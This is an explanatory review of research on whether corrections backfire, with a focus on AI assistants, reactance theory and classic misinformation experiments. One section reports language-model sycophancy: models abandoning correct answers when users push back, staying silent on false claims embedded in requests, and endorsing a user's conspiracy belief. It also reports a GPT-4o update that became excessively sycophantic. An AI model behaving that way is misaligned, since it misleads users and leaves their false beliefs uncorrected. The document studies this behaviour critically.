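# Do AI Assistants' Corrections Backfire? Reactance and the Wording of Corrections

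## What does it mean for a correction to backfire?

A correction is a message telling someone that a claim they believe or have encountered is false, whether or not it explains why. A backfire effect occurs when a correction leaves people believing the false claim more than they would have without it. Psychologists have looked for this effect mostly in responses to fact-checks, news reports and health leaflets. It might also occur when AI assistants correct mistaken assumptions in users' questions.

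Take a user who thinks that lightning never strikes the same place twice, a myth that Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, class as relatively harmless. On a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) she gives it 80. An assistant tells her that it is false, since lightning hits some tall buildings again and again. Later she rates the claim a second time. Broadly, there are five ways this could go:

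- Her rating falls, say to 30. The correction has worked, at least for now.
- Her rating stays at 80. The message has had no effect on the belief.
- Her rating stays at 80, but she is angry at the assistant or trusts it less.
- Her rating falls to 30, yet the myth still shapes her reasoning. In the next storm she shelters under a tree that lightning split last summer, because it has "already had its turn".
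- Her rating rises, say to 90.

Only the rise to 90 could be a backfire effect. If a belief doesn't change, the correction has failed to persuade, and Zhao and Fink (2021), in *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages*, argue for studying movement in the wrong direction as a separate outcome. Anger doesn't make a correction a backfire, because a person can be furious with whoever corrected them without changing their belief. Anger is still a bad outcome, and it may be a sign of reactance, the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom, which is one proposed cause of backfire.

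The user under the tree illustrates what psychologists call the continued influence effect, in which people go on relying on a false claim after a correction, even when they remember the correction and accept it. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual experiment. Participants read a report of a fire that names arson as the likely cause. A later message corrects the arson claim, either by simply negating it (a retraction) or by explaining why it was wrong (a refutation). The researchers then ask questions that don't mention the claim directly, such as what the authorities should do now. Many participants still answer as if the fire were arson. One explanation is that the correction doesn't erase the claim from memory, so the two compete and people sometimes draw on the claim.

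This result is disappointing, but the correction has still done some good. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, do not count it as backfire. They also exclude belief regression, where a rating drops after the correction and then rises again over the following weeks. In both cases people did move in the intended direction. Whether a result counts as backfire also depends somewhat on what researchers measure. Some studies measure how strongly people believe the claim, others measure what they intend to do, and others use indirect questions like those about the fire. If people who had read the correction relied on the arson story more than people who had not, that would count as backfire on the indirect measure, whatever their stated belief.

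A related term, the boomerang effect, covers any persuasive message that moves people away from its goal. Byrne and Hart (2009), in *Communication Yearbook 33*, collected cases from health campaigns, advertising and television. In one, tenth-grade pupils who saw anti-smoking messages were more likely to say they would soon try a cigarette if the message explicitly told them not to smoke. This could happen even if none of the pupils held a false belief. A backfire effect is the narrower case in which the message is a correction. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* notes that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. This makes it easy to mistake evidence about warnings and commands for evidence about corrections of fact.

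### Why a rise is not enough

Suppose the user does go from 80 to 90. The assistant's correction may not be the cause, because people's answers also change for other reasons. She may never have had a settled view, so she picked a different number the second time. She may have read something about lightning in the meantime. Answering the question the first time may also have raised her rating, because people tend to find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before (the illusory truth effect).

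Regression to the mean can also distort the results. Any single rating is partly luck, so people who gave an unusually low answer the first time will tend to give a higher one the second time, and people who gave an unusually high answer will tend to give a lower one. This can look like backfire among people who start low. Among people who start at 80, it probably makes a correction look more effective than it was.

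The remedy is a control group of similar people who rate the claim twice, at the same interval, with no correction in between. Ideally, the researchers assign people to the two groups at random. The effect of the correction is then the change in the corrected group minus the change in the control group, and a backfire effect is a difference above zero. Some invented numbers show how much this result can differ from a simple before-and-after comparison.

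| Case | Corrected group | Control group | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correction works | 80 to 60 | 80 to 82 | −22 |
| Belief rises, but there is no backfire | 80 to 83 | 80 to 86 | −3 |
| Belief falls, and there is a backfire | 80 to 77 | 80 to 72 | +5 |

Every average in the last row went down, but the correction still did harm if belief in the myth would have fallen faster without it.

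*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this matters in practice, through two experiments with American participants. In the first, 388 people rated their belief in 21 false claims, mixed in with 21 true ones, from 0 to 10. About half of them then read a short correction after each false claim, similar to what an assistant might write. It repeated the claim, stated that it was false and gave two or three sentences of explanation with a reputable source. Three weeks later everyone rated the claims again. The researchers counted a rise of two points or more as a backfire, because a one-point rise could just be someone wavering between 7 and 8.

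On the average claim, 12.65% of the corrected participants raised their rating by that much, compared with 24.03% of the control group, who received no correction. Because rises were nearly twice as common without a correction, the 12.65% doesn't by itself show that corrections backfire on about one person in eight. The first experiment was weaker because it did not assign people to groups at random. The second did, with 532 participants, and rises were again significantly more common in the control group.

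Seeing a false claim twice without any correction nudges belief upwards, and average belief in the control groups did rise slightly in both experiments, so the control group may set too easy a standard. The researchers therefore also compared the corrected group's ratings after three weeks with the control group's first ratings, which repetition could not have affected. The corrected group still believed the false claims less, by more than one standard deviation in each experiment.

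A correction can also introduce a myth to someone who had never heard it. Testing for this effect requires a different control group, made up of people who have seen neither the myth nor the correction. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes experiments that make this comparison. The comparison matters little in the lightning example, because the user brought up the myth herself, but it would matter for an assistant that volunteers a list of common misconceptions.

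### Groups, subgroups and single answers

"Corrections backfire" can mean at least three different things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

Backfiring can mean that average belief in the false claim ended up higher among everyone who received the correction than in the control group. This is the plainest meaning, and it matters most for a general rule about whether to correct people.

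It can also mean that belief rose in a subgroup, such as the supporters of one party, while the average fell. If ninety users out of a hundred drop by 20 points and the other ten climb by 10, the average drops by 17 and doesn't show that anyone's belief rose. A subgroup effect could be real and important, but it is also easy to produce by accident, because a researcher who divides the same data by party, age, education and interest in politics will sooner or later find a group whose ratings went up. In a 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe a vaccine experiment with 315 adults in which the people most favourable to vaccines at the start became less favourable after the intervention. The experimenters attributed this to regression to the mean. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also criticize the press and science blogs for presenting backfire effects reported in subgroups as true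 of everybody and of every correction.

The remaining sense concerns one person's answer, and the evidence can't settle whether a correction backfired in this sense. Our user either received the correction or didn't, and nobody can observe what she would have answered in the other case. We therefore can't tell from her move from 80 to 90 alone whether the correction caused it. Researchers can count how many people rise in each group and compare the two rates, as in the experiments above. A screenshot of a user becoming more insistent after a chatbot contradicted them may show a real change, but without a control group, it can't show that the contradiction caused it.

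The subgroup question is probably the hardest of these to set aside for an assistant with a very large number of users. Those users will include every subgroup, so a good average effect is only partly reassuring. But a designer can't do much with a subgroup effect that appears among one set of people in one study and a different set in the next, which is roughly the pattern the review found.

### Language models and their habit of agreeing

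The assistants run on large language models, which are programs that generate text one word, or part of a word, at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word or part of a word across an enormous amount of text. They then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and after that on people's judgments about which of two responses is better.

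A prompt is the text that the model responds to, including the user's message and often standing instructions from the company that runs the service. Small differences in a prompt can determine whether the model corrects a false statement at all. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages by putting the same false statements into different prompts. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. Others included it in a request for information, such as a student asking for search terms for an exam topic or a professor asking for papers. Most of the models disputed the statement less often when it was part of such a request, and less often when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend. About 65% of responses to the requests for information contained any disagreement. So a user with a false belief may get no correction even from a model that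 would have called the claim false if asked directly.

Part of the reason is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of its own judgment. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) gives the example of a model that supports a user's belief in a conspiracy theory instead of contesting it. One way to measure sycophancy is to have the user object to a model's correct answer and see whether the model abandons it. On a test of this type, Yang and colleagues found that the finished versions of three small open models did so at rates between 43% and 68%. Most of the sycophancy in these models was present before the last of the training stages above, though researchers have commonly blamed that stage, reasoning that people reward flattery.

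### Why a designer would want to know

If correcting people often strengthened their false beliefs, an assistant would have good reason to soften its corrections or keep quiet. Swire-Thompson and colleagues write that people often cite the backfire effect as a reason not to correct misinformation.

A designer may also have reasons to soften corrections that don't depend on backfire. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a May 2024 document on how the company wanted its models to behave, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (*Introducing the Model Spec*). Respect for the user's own judgment could justify such a default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that if information changes someone's mind, "that is a feature". Evidence of frequent backfire would weaken this objection considerably, because the information would then be changing minds in the wrong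 direction.

Softening corrections also has risks. If a model already tends to agree with users, encouraging it to soften its corrections can easily lead it to omit them, and a user may not notice that a hedged correction disagrees with her. Written rules only partly prevent these problems. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy.

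Wording can still matter even if backfire is rare. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020) advises people not to hold back corrections out of fear that they will backfire, but that leaves open how to word them. A curt "that's wrong" might never push anyone's rating above 80 and still do badly, if the user closes the window with her belief intact and doesn't ask the next time.

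## How could reactance turn a correction into a stronger false belief?

If a correction really does move the lightning user from 80 to 90, one possible explanation is reactance. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and he and Sharon Brehm restated it in 1981. It is a general theory of what people do when someone limits their choices, and much of the research on it concerns drinking, smoking and other habits. Applying it to a belief about lightning takes some extra steps, and a few of them are questionable.

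### Brehm's theory, step by step

Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on reactance, set out the theory as a sequence:

1. The person has a freedom. She believes that she can do a certain thing or hold a certain position. She has to be aware of this freedom and feel capable of using it.
2. Something threatens the freedom or removes it. A ban removes it, while pressure and attempts to persuade only threaten it. Even a favour can be a threat, if she feels pressed to return it.
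3. She experiences reactance, an aroused state in which she wants the freedom back.
4. She tries to restore the freedom. The most direct way is to do whatever the message told her not to do.

Suppose the assistant tells our user, "You must stop believing this." She feels free to make up her own mind about storms, and the assistant seems to be making it up for her. This annoys her, so she tells herself that lightning really never strikes twice, and believes it more firmly than before to prove that nobody else decides what she thinks.

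The backfire comes only at the last step, where the user has other options. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of underage college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. A student who couldn't get alcohol might watch friends drink instead. People can also relieve reactance by turning hostile towards whoever threatened them, or by deciding this person isn't worth listening to.

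In Brehm's account, reactance grows with the importance of the freedom, the severity of the threat and the number of freedoms at stake. A freedom should also matter more when nothing else meets the same need, so taking a hungry person's only food should provoke more reactance than taking one dish from a full table. Experiments have shown that harsher threats provoke more reactance, and that people resist more when they can see that someone wants to persuade them. But Rosenberg and colleagues found little research on the number of freedoms, and some of it did not support Brehm's claim. They also describe a newer proposal, the reactive spiral, in which one threat leaves a person more sensitive to the next. If that is right, an assistant that corrects the same user three times in a row could meet more resistance each time.

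One early experiment tested the idea about numbers on people's opinions, so it is closer to our question than most. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, told pairs of students at Duke University that they would write short essays on five issues. The first was whether to end federal aid to church-run schools. Each student believed the other would choose which side they both had to argue. She then received a note, supposedly from the other student but actually from the experimenters, which always assigned her the side she already favoured. In the control group the note was polite: "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you." The remaining students read "I've decided we will both agree with this." Half of them expected an order like this for the first essay only, and half for all five.

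Before writing anything, the students rated their opinions again on a 31-point scale. Those who got the polite note moved 1.37 points further towards their own side. Those who expected a single order moved 0.27 points away from it, which was not significantly different from the control group's shift. Those who expected five orders moved 4.17 points away.

This result is odd because the students were ordered to defend what they already thought, and useful because nobody had argued with them, so they had no unwelcome evidence to resist. The groups rated the other student about equally likable and competent, so dislike probably doesn't explain the result either. But each group had only 30 students, and the finding may not be robust. Eyres (1974) used the same procedure in a master's thesis, and his main analysis did not find that students moved away or that the effect grew with the number of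 freedoms.

Sensenig and Brehm also explain why most attempts at influence don't boomerang. The message may contain good reasons, it may come from an expert, or people may not care much about the issue. Reactance then only weakens the message. Suppose the explanation about tall buildings would lower our user's rating by 50 points on its own, and her annoyance raises it by 15. Her rating would fall from 80 to 45, so reactance would make the correction less persuasive without causing a backfire. For her to end up above 80, her annoyance would have to raise the rating by more than the explanation lowers it. A bare order, like the notes at Duke, is much less persuasive on its own, so it takes less reactance to cause a backfire.

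### Measuring reactance

For a long time, researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects. If people moved away from a message, researchers counted that as a sign of reactance, so explaining the movement by reactance was circular. Brehm thought that nobody could measure reactance directly.

In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen studied reactance using messages about flossing and alcohol. They measured how angry people felt and how many negative thoughts they had about the message. They then compared four accounts of reactance: anger alone, negative thoughts alone, both with separate effects, and a single state that shows up as both. The single state fitted the data best, and researchers call this the intertwined model. A perceived threat to freedom comes before reactance, and researchers measure the threat separately by asking people whether the message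 tried to decide for them, pressure them or manipulate them.

*Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* reports that Stephen Rains tested the intertwined model in a 2013 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 20 studies, and that it performed better than the four other models he compared it with. Most tests of the model have used persuasive messages, according to *Applying reactance theory to study consumer responses to COVID restrictions*. That is a limitation for studying lockdowns, but less of one for studying corrections, which are also persuasive messages.

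A later meta-analysis of 33 studies, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), estimates the strength of the links in the sequence. It reports each one as a correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Threatening language and anger | 0.21 |
| Threatening language and negative thoughts | 0.17 |
| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 |
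| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 |

These figures are fairly small. If the links form a simple causal chain, the effect of threatening language on persuasion through anger is roughly 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05. A negative correlation between anger and persuasion doesn't show that anyone came to believe the false claim more strongly. The correlation would also be negative if calm readers lowered their belief ratings by 20 points and angry readers lowered theirs by 5.

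Another difficulty is that threats to freedom aren't the only cause of anger and negative thoughts. Allen, Levine and Kim (2017), in *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang*, found the same mixture after personal insults and after poor arguments. Only the insults caused a boomerang, while threats to freedom and poor arguments just made people resist. So a user who is angry and critical after a correction may feel that the assistant is trying to control her, or may simply have found it rude or unconvincing.

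The separate questions about threat help to tell these apart, but only imperfectly. Someone who calls a message manipulative may be defending her freedom, or she may just think it is dishonest. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats concern about deception as a separate motive from threats to freedom and reluctance to change.

People also differ in how readily they react against pressure. Researchers call this lasting tendency trait reactance and measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". In one experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a message presenting COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory provoked more reactance than one presenting it as voluntary, but only among people high in the trait. If corrections work the same way, they could backfire among these people.

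Some psychologists, though, think reactance is better understood as a passing state than as a personality trait. They point out that scores on the best-known scale aren't consistently related to how people respond to threatening messages, and they suspect that such scales may only measure people's general emotional tendencies.

### Commodity theory and censored messages

In 1968 the psychologist Timothy Brock proposed another theory under which trying to take something away can make it more attractive. According to his commodity theory, people value a useful thing more when it is hard to get. This applies to information, because one person can pass it on to another or withhold it. A rumour that only a few insiders know should therefore seem more valuable, and perhaps more convincing, than the same rumour on a billboard.

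Researchers mainly interested in reactance have tested how censorship affects opinions. In 1971 Richard Ashmore and colleagues told students that the dean had censored a speech they were due to hear. The students' opinions moved towards the position of the speech, though they never heard it.

Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, ran a more complex version with 194 students at the University of North Carolina. The speech argued either that police should never be allowed on campus, a position students generally opposed, or that mixed dormitories were good for university life, which they generally favoured. The supposed censor was either a group they liked (the campus YM-YWCA) or one they disliked (the John Birch Society, a far-right organisation). Some students also heard that the censor had just finished a two-year study of the subject, which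 made it seem expert.

In seven of the eight combinations, censorship made students want to hear the speech more and moved their opinions towards it. On the police question, where 1 meant agreement with the speech and 21 meant disagreement, the control group averaged 16.44, while three of the censored groups averaged between 10.95 and 12.42. The exception was the group told that well-liked experts had censored the speech about police. These students wanted to hear it less than the control group did and still opposed its message, averaging 17.52.

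Worchel and colleagues explain the seven cases by reactance and the exception by balance theory, the idea that people like to agree with those they admire. Commodity theory would also explain the seven cases, by scarcity, since the students could no longer hear the speech. But the speech was just as unavailable in the exceptional case, so neither scarcity nor reactance can fully explain the results.

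For false beliefs, the predictions of the two theories come apart as follows.

| Situation | Reactance theory | Commodity theory |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant orders the user to drop a claim but discusses it freely | Belief may rise | No reason for a rise |
| The assistant refuses to discuss the claim | Interest rises, and belief may rise | Interest rises, and belief may rise |
| Few people know the claim, but nobody is keeping it from the user | No reason for a rise | Interest rises, and belief may rise |

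An ordinary correction is closest to the first row. It often repeats the claim, and the user can still look it up, so the claim is no scarcer than before. Commodity theory therefore poorly explains why a correction would backfire. It could matter more when an assistant refuses to talk about a conspiracy theory, but even then, the user might want to hear more about the conspiracy theory without believing it.

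### Is a factual belief a freedom?

Reactance theory has its own problem with corrections, because a correction may not threaten a freedom at all. Sensenig and Brehm assumed that people generally feel free to choose their position on "attitudinal or opinion issues". That seems reasonable for school funding, where people can take sides, but less obvious for lightning. Our user can't simply decide to believe something about storms. She thinks her belief is true, and she probably doesn't see it as a choice. If a freedom is something she feels able to exercise, holding this belief may not count as one.

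However, she may value related freedoms, such as making up her own mind or being left alone to stay undecided. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists the freedom not to commit to any position as one that a persuasive message can threaten. Many false beliefs also support a decision. A parent who thinks that vaccines cause autism has to decide whether to vaccinate her child, and she may hear a correction as pressure to choose differently. Reactance is a more plausible explanation of backfire in her case than in the lightning case.

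The existing research doesn't settle this, because most of it is about behaviour. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies with 10,658 participants in total and found results generally in line with reactance theory, though they varied a lot between studies. All 35 studies dealt with personal health topics such as smoking and alcohol, according to PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*.

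Some research on chatbots has the same limitation. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, studied how people respond when a chatbot corrects their plans, such as having a burger, fries and a coke, rather than their factual beliefs. Unlike "You should not eat a burger," a correction of fact such as "A burger has more salt in it than you think" doesn't tell a person what to do, at least on the surface.

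### From reactance to a stronger belief

Even if a correction provokes reactance, the user can feel free again without believing the myth more. She can decide that the assistant is biased and leave her rating at 80. Something like this happened in the censorship experiment, where students generally liked the YM-YWCA less after it censored a speech.

Sensenig and Brehm thought their students changed their opinions partly because the experiment left them few other ways to assert themselves. The students had to write the essay, and they couldn't answer the note. Someone talking to an assistant can argue back, insult it or close the window, so by the same reasoning, entrenchment should be less likely in a conversation than in the experiment. But a user who argues back may think of new reasons for her view, and those could strengthen her belief whether or not she cares about her freedom.

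Studies that look for the whole sequence disagree. Bessarabova (2010) found that highly threatening messages produced a boomerang in both attitudes and intentions. Zhao (2017), in *Testing a Dual Path Framework of the Boomerang Effect*, reached a different result in a study of 458 people that used messages about the legal ages for drinking and marriage. The messages varied in whether they used threatening language and whether their arguments were good or poor, and control groups read no message.

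When a message opposed people's views, as a correction does, it boomeranged among those who read poor arguments and those who already held their views strongly. Poor arguments led to the boomerang mainly through counter-arguing rather than anger. Threats to freedom instead led to negative thoughts that weren't attempts to refute the message. When a message agreed with people's views, perceived threat did not predict a boomerang either, which conflicts with the result from Duke. But people high in trait reactance did tend to move away from these agreeable messages because of anger.

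The "beliefs" in Zhao's study were mostly opinions about policy, such as how far to lower the drinking age, and its 458 participants were split into 18 groups of only about 25 each. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that reactance explains backfire. If it carries over to AI assistants, a bad argument is more likely to make a correction backfire than a bossy tone is.

### Other ways a correction could backfire

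The best-known report of a backfire effect did not rely on reactance. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people mock news articles in which President Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions included a correction. *Nudges in a post-truth world* (Levy, 2017) recounts that conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons than those who didn't.

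Nyhan and Reifler explained backfire as motivated reasoning, or judging evidence by whether it supports the conclusion one wants. They suggested that people who argue hard against unwelcome information can end up with more reasons for their view than they started with. The philosopher Levy reviews several explanations of backfire, but reactance isn't one of them. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* does apply reactance to political attitudes, using it to explain why people attack the source of a message they disagree with or argue against what it says.

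A classic experiment that Levy describes shows how motivated reasoning could strengthen a belief without any threat to freedom. People with strong views on capital punishment read two equally strong sets of evidence, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Afterwards, they were more convinced of what they already believed. The likely reason is that they looked much harder for flaws in the evidence they disliked, so they felt they had gained good evidence for their side and none against it.

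Researchers could tell motivated reasoning apart from reactance by keeping the argument the same and varying only the pressure. If motivated reasoning is the cause, a user should resist an unwelcome fact even when she reads it in an encyclopedia, which isn't addressed to her. If the cause is reactance, resistance should grow with the pressure, and people should resist even an order to believe something they already like, as the students at Duke did. Counting counter-arguments wouldn't be enough, because both explanations involve them.

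A correction could also threaten someone's identity. If a belief marks them as a member of a party or church, giving it up may feel like betraying the group. Levy describes another study by Nyhan and Reifler, on myths about President Obama's policies. When a liberal news channel reported a rebuttal from a liberal think tank, conservatives' attitudes towards Obama became more negative. When the channel and the think tank were both conservative, the correction worked.

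Identity seems to explain that result, but Levy thinks conservatives had more reason to regard the conservative sources as reliable and well-meaning. Reactance could also explain it, since Rosenberg and colleagues report that a message can provoke less reactance when its source seems similar to the reader. Changing the source therefore can't show which explanation is right. It would be better to compare beliefs that are tied to a group with beliefs that aren't. A rude order to give up the lightning myth might provoke reactance but probably wouldn't threaten anyone's identity, while a gentle correction of a claim that matters to a party could threaten its supporters' identity without putting much pressure on them.

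Repetition could also strengthen a false belief, even in people who are neither angry nor attached to the claim. A correction usually repeats the myth, and familiar statements are easier to process, which could make the myth seem more believable. This is called the illusory truth effect. People may also remember the myth and forget that it was false. In one experiment that Levy cites, people read health claims labelled "true" or "false", and after a delay they were more likely to misremember false claims as true than true claims as false.

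A backfire caused by familiarity should appear even in people who don't care about the claim, be stronger after several days than immediately, and disappear when the correction avoids repeating the myth. Reactance depends on the pressure people feel, so a correction could provoke it without mentioning the myth, and the anger should show up immediately. If our user was calm when the assistant corrected her, rated the claim at 30 that afternoon and at 90 a week later, reactance would be an unlikely cause.

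## Do corrections by people and news outlets backfire?

Corrections usually don't backfire. On average, people who read that a claim is false believe it somewhat less afterwards, and researchers who looked for backfire have mostly not found it. The idea that corrections often backfire comes largely from the Iraq experiment that Levy recounts. The same researchers ran five experiments, including that one, and three found no backfire.

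### The Iraq experiment and its companions

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, studied undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, 130 in autumn 2005 and 197 in spring 2006. Each student read a mock news article in which a public figure made or implied a misleading claim. Some randomly chosen students got a version with an extra paragraph of correct information. All the students then rated how much they agreed with the claim, from 1 to 5.

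In the first Iraq article, President Bush warned of "a real risk" that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which could suggest that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The correction reported a CIA finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons and no programme to make them when the US invaded.

| Claim | Year | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction | 2005 | Backfired among conservatives |
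| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction | 2006 | Worked among conservatives |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | 2006 | Backfired among conservatives |
| Bush banned stem cell research | 2006 | Worked among centrists and conservatives, but not liberals |
| The US fought in Afghanistan for the sake of a gas pipeline | 2006 | No significant effect |

None of the corrections significantly raised belief among the students as a whole. The backfires appeared only among conservatives, and the samples were small. In 2005, 32% of conservatives who read no correction agreed with the claim about Iraq, compared with 64% of those who read one, but this comparison included only 33 conservatives. For the tax claim, the figures were 36% and 67%, with only 60 conservatives in the comparison.

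Nyhan and Reifler also fitted a straight line to the 2005 data. They scored ideology from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative) and estimated that the correction changed a student's rating by about 0.24 + 0.36 × ideology. This gives a fall of 0.84 points for a very liberal student, and a rise of 0.96 for a conservative student and 1.32 for a very conservative one.

The line makes the data look more regular than they were. Kristin Sainani, a Stanford professor who co-hosts the statistics podcast Normal Curves, reanalysed the original data and found that the backfire came mostly from students who called themselves "conservative". Their average rating was 2.8 without the correction and 4.2 with it, but there were only five of them in each group. All four "very conservative" students happened to be in the control group, so the estimated rise of 1.32 points is for a category in which no one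 saw the correction. The students also rated the claim only once, after reading the article, and with five people in each group, chance could easily have put those who already believed the claim more firmly in the corrected group.

When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the claim. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the Bush administration had been moving away from weapons as its case for the war and that fewer conservatives now thought Iraq was the country's most important problem. To see whether the most committed conservatives still resisted the correction, they looked separately at students who considered Iraq the most important problem. The correction had no significant effect on the conservatives in this group, but there were only eight of them, and Nyhan and Reifler concede that this analysis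 "pushes the data to the limit".

They had also simplified the question, which may have mattered a good deal. In 2005 the students rated their agreement with one long sentence, which said that Iraq had a weapons programme and large stockpiles but that Saddam Hussein managed to hide or destroy them just before American forces arrived. The correction mentioned that he had decided to destroy his chemical weapons in the 1990s. A student could have accepted the whole correction and still agreed with part of the sentence.

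The tax correction was also unclear. It gave figures showing that revenue fell after the tax cuts, but it mentioned "recent increases" and never said outright that the claim was false. An assistant that tells a user "No, that's a myth" and explains why is giving a more explicit correction.

### Looking for backfire on 52 issues

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and none of the corrections backfired. The issues included the kinds of polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter had expected to find backfire on both the left and the right, and had planned to work out which issues provoked it in each.

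An earlier version of their research, with 8,100 people and 36 issues, did include one backfire, again about weapons in Iraq. Wood told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that it appeared when they used a "convoluted" question but not a simpler one. The result could be due to chance. Even if corrections had no effect, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would produce a false backfire on about one issue in 40. But this backfire was on the same issue as the one in 2005 and depended on the question, so the wording is probably a better explanation. Porter suggested another explanation, that the Iraq war may have been unusually capable of causing backfire because it aroused such intense and lasting feeling. Even then, a backfire on such an unusual issue would be a poor basis for a general rule about corrections.

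People responded more to some corrections than to others. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a significant improvement on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Wood told Poynter that people are especially happy to accept a correction when it contradicts the other side. This is consistent with a mild form of motivated reasoning, in which people still move towards an unwelcome fact, but less far than towards a welcome one.

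People can also accept a correction without changing the opinions that seemed to rest on the false claim. Wood and Porter found no difference in policy preferences between people who had read corrections and people who had not. In *Processing political misinformation*, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) found a similar result when they corrected false statements Donald Trump made while campaigning in 2015, such as that vaccines cause autism. The 1,776 participants rated their belief in each statement from 0 to 10, read a short explanation with a reputable source, and rated it again either immediately or a week later. Republicans who supported Trump believed his false statements less after the corrections but were no less willing to vote for him.

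One reason corrections seem to fail more often than they do may be that people can accept a correction and still support the same politician. Someone who argues with a relative about vaccines and Trump, and finds that the relative still supports Trump, may not notice that the relative has conceded the point about vaccines.

### Why false beliefs last

By 2021 Nyhan, one of the original researchers, had also concluded that backfire was not the main problem. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, he calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice" and complains that journalists and other researchers exaggerated what he and Reifler had found. In their original paper, they had said only that corrections in news reports may fail and can sometimes make things worse.

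But many false beliefs survive for years. In a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. He offers several other explanations for why such beliefs would last if corrections usually work.

One problem is that the effects of corrections wear off. When President Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more people accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 that share had fallen back to its earlier level. Meanwhile, people may keep hearing the false claim from politicians and media they trust, and these repeated messages can counteract a single fact-check.

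Corrections also often fail to reach the people who need them, in which case they can neither backfire nor help. Nyhan describes a study of Americans' web use before the 2016 election. When fact-checkers had examined an article from an untrustworthy website, only 3% of the people who read the article also read the fact-check.

Nyhan also thinks that people often believe false headlines because they haven't thought about them much, rather than to defend a political position. People who stop to deliberate are less likely to believe false headlines than people who answer at once. Some survey respondents may say what they would like to be true, but Nyhan doubts that this explains much, since paying people for correct answers only modestly reduces false beliefs on prominent issues.

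An assistant's corrections reach the people who hold the false belief, at least when they mention it. Our user with the lightning myth gets her correction in the same conversation, whereas she might never see a newspaper's fact-check. But her new belief could still fade, and a user whose favourite politician repeats a myth every week will hear the myth far more often than the assistant's correction.

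### Does repeating a myth spread it?

Another worry is that corrections make myths more familiar and therefore easier to believe. For years, people supported this with an unpublished study in which Skurnik and colleagues gave participants a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. According to a 2007 review by one of the researchers, participants who read the flyer were less favourable to vaccination half an hour later, and less inclined to get vaccinated, than those who had read nothing.

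Sainani found a draft of the study in an internet archive and discusses it on Normal Curves. The draft's results don't match the review. People who had read the flyer rated the vaccine's importance at 3 out of 9, compared with 4 in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their intention to get vaccinated was practically the same as the control group's, at 3.2 and 3.1. The draft may not be the final version, but it gives little support to the warnings that people based on the study. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes a later experiment by Cameron and colleagues that used the same flyer and tested people after a week. The flyer reduced misconceptions more than a version that gave only the facts.

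In a study published in 2017, Pluviano and colleagues gave some students a booklet that set vaccine myths beside the facts. A week later, these students believed more strongly that vaccines cause autism, and were less willing to vaccinate a future child, than students who had read about medical errors instead. However, the study had only 120 students in four groups, and the researchers did not report how they assigned students to them. They also did not account for students' earlier answers when comparing the groups, so the groups could have differed from the start.

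Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 people in Britain and improved it by comparing people's answers before and after the corrections and measuring each attitude with seven questions instead of one. They also added a group that saw only the myths, each labelled as a myth, with no facts to explain why. If familiarity causes backfire, this group should have been the most likely to show it. But none of the groups became more misinformed than the control group, immediately or after a week, and the booklet of myths and facts reduced misconceptions.

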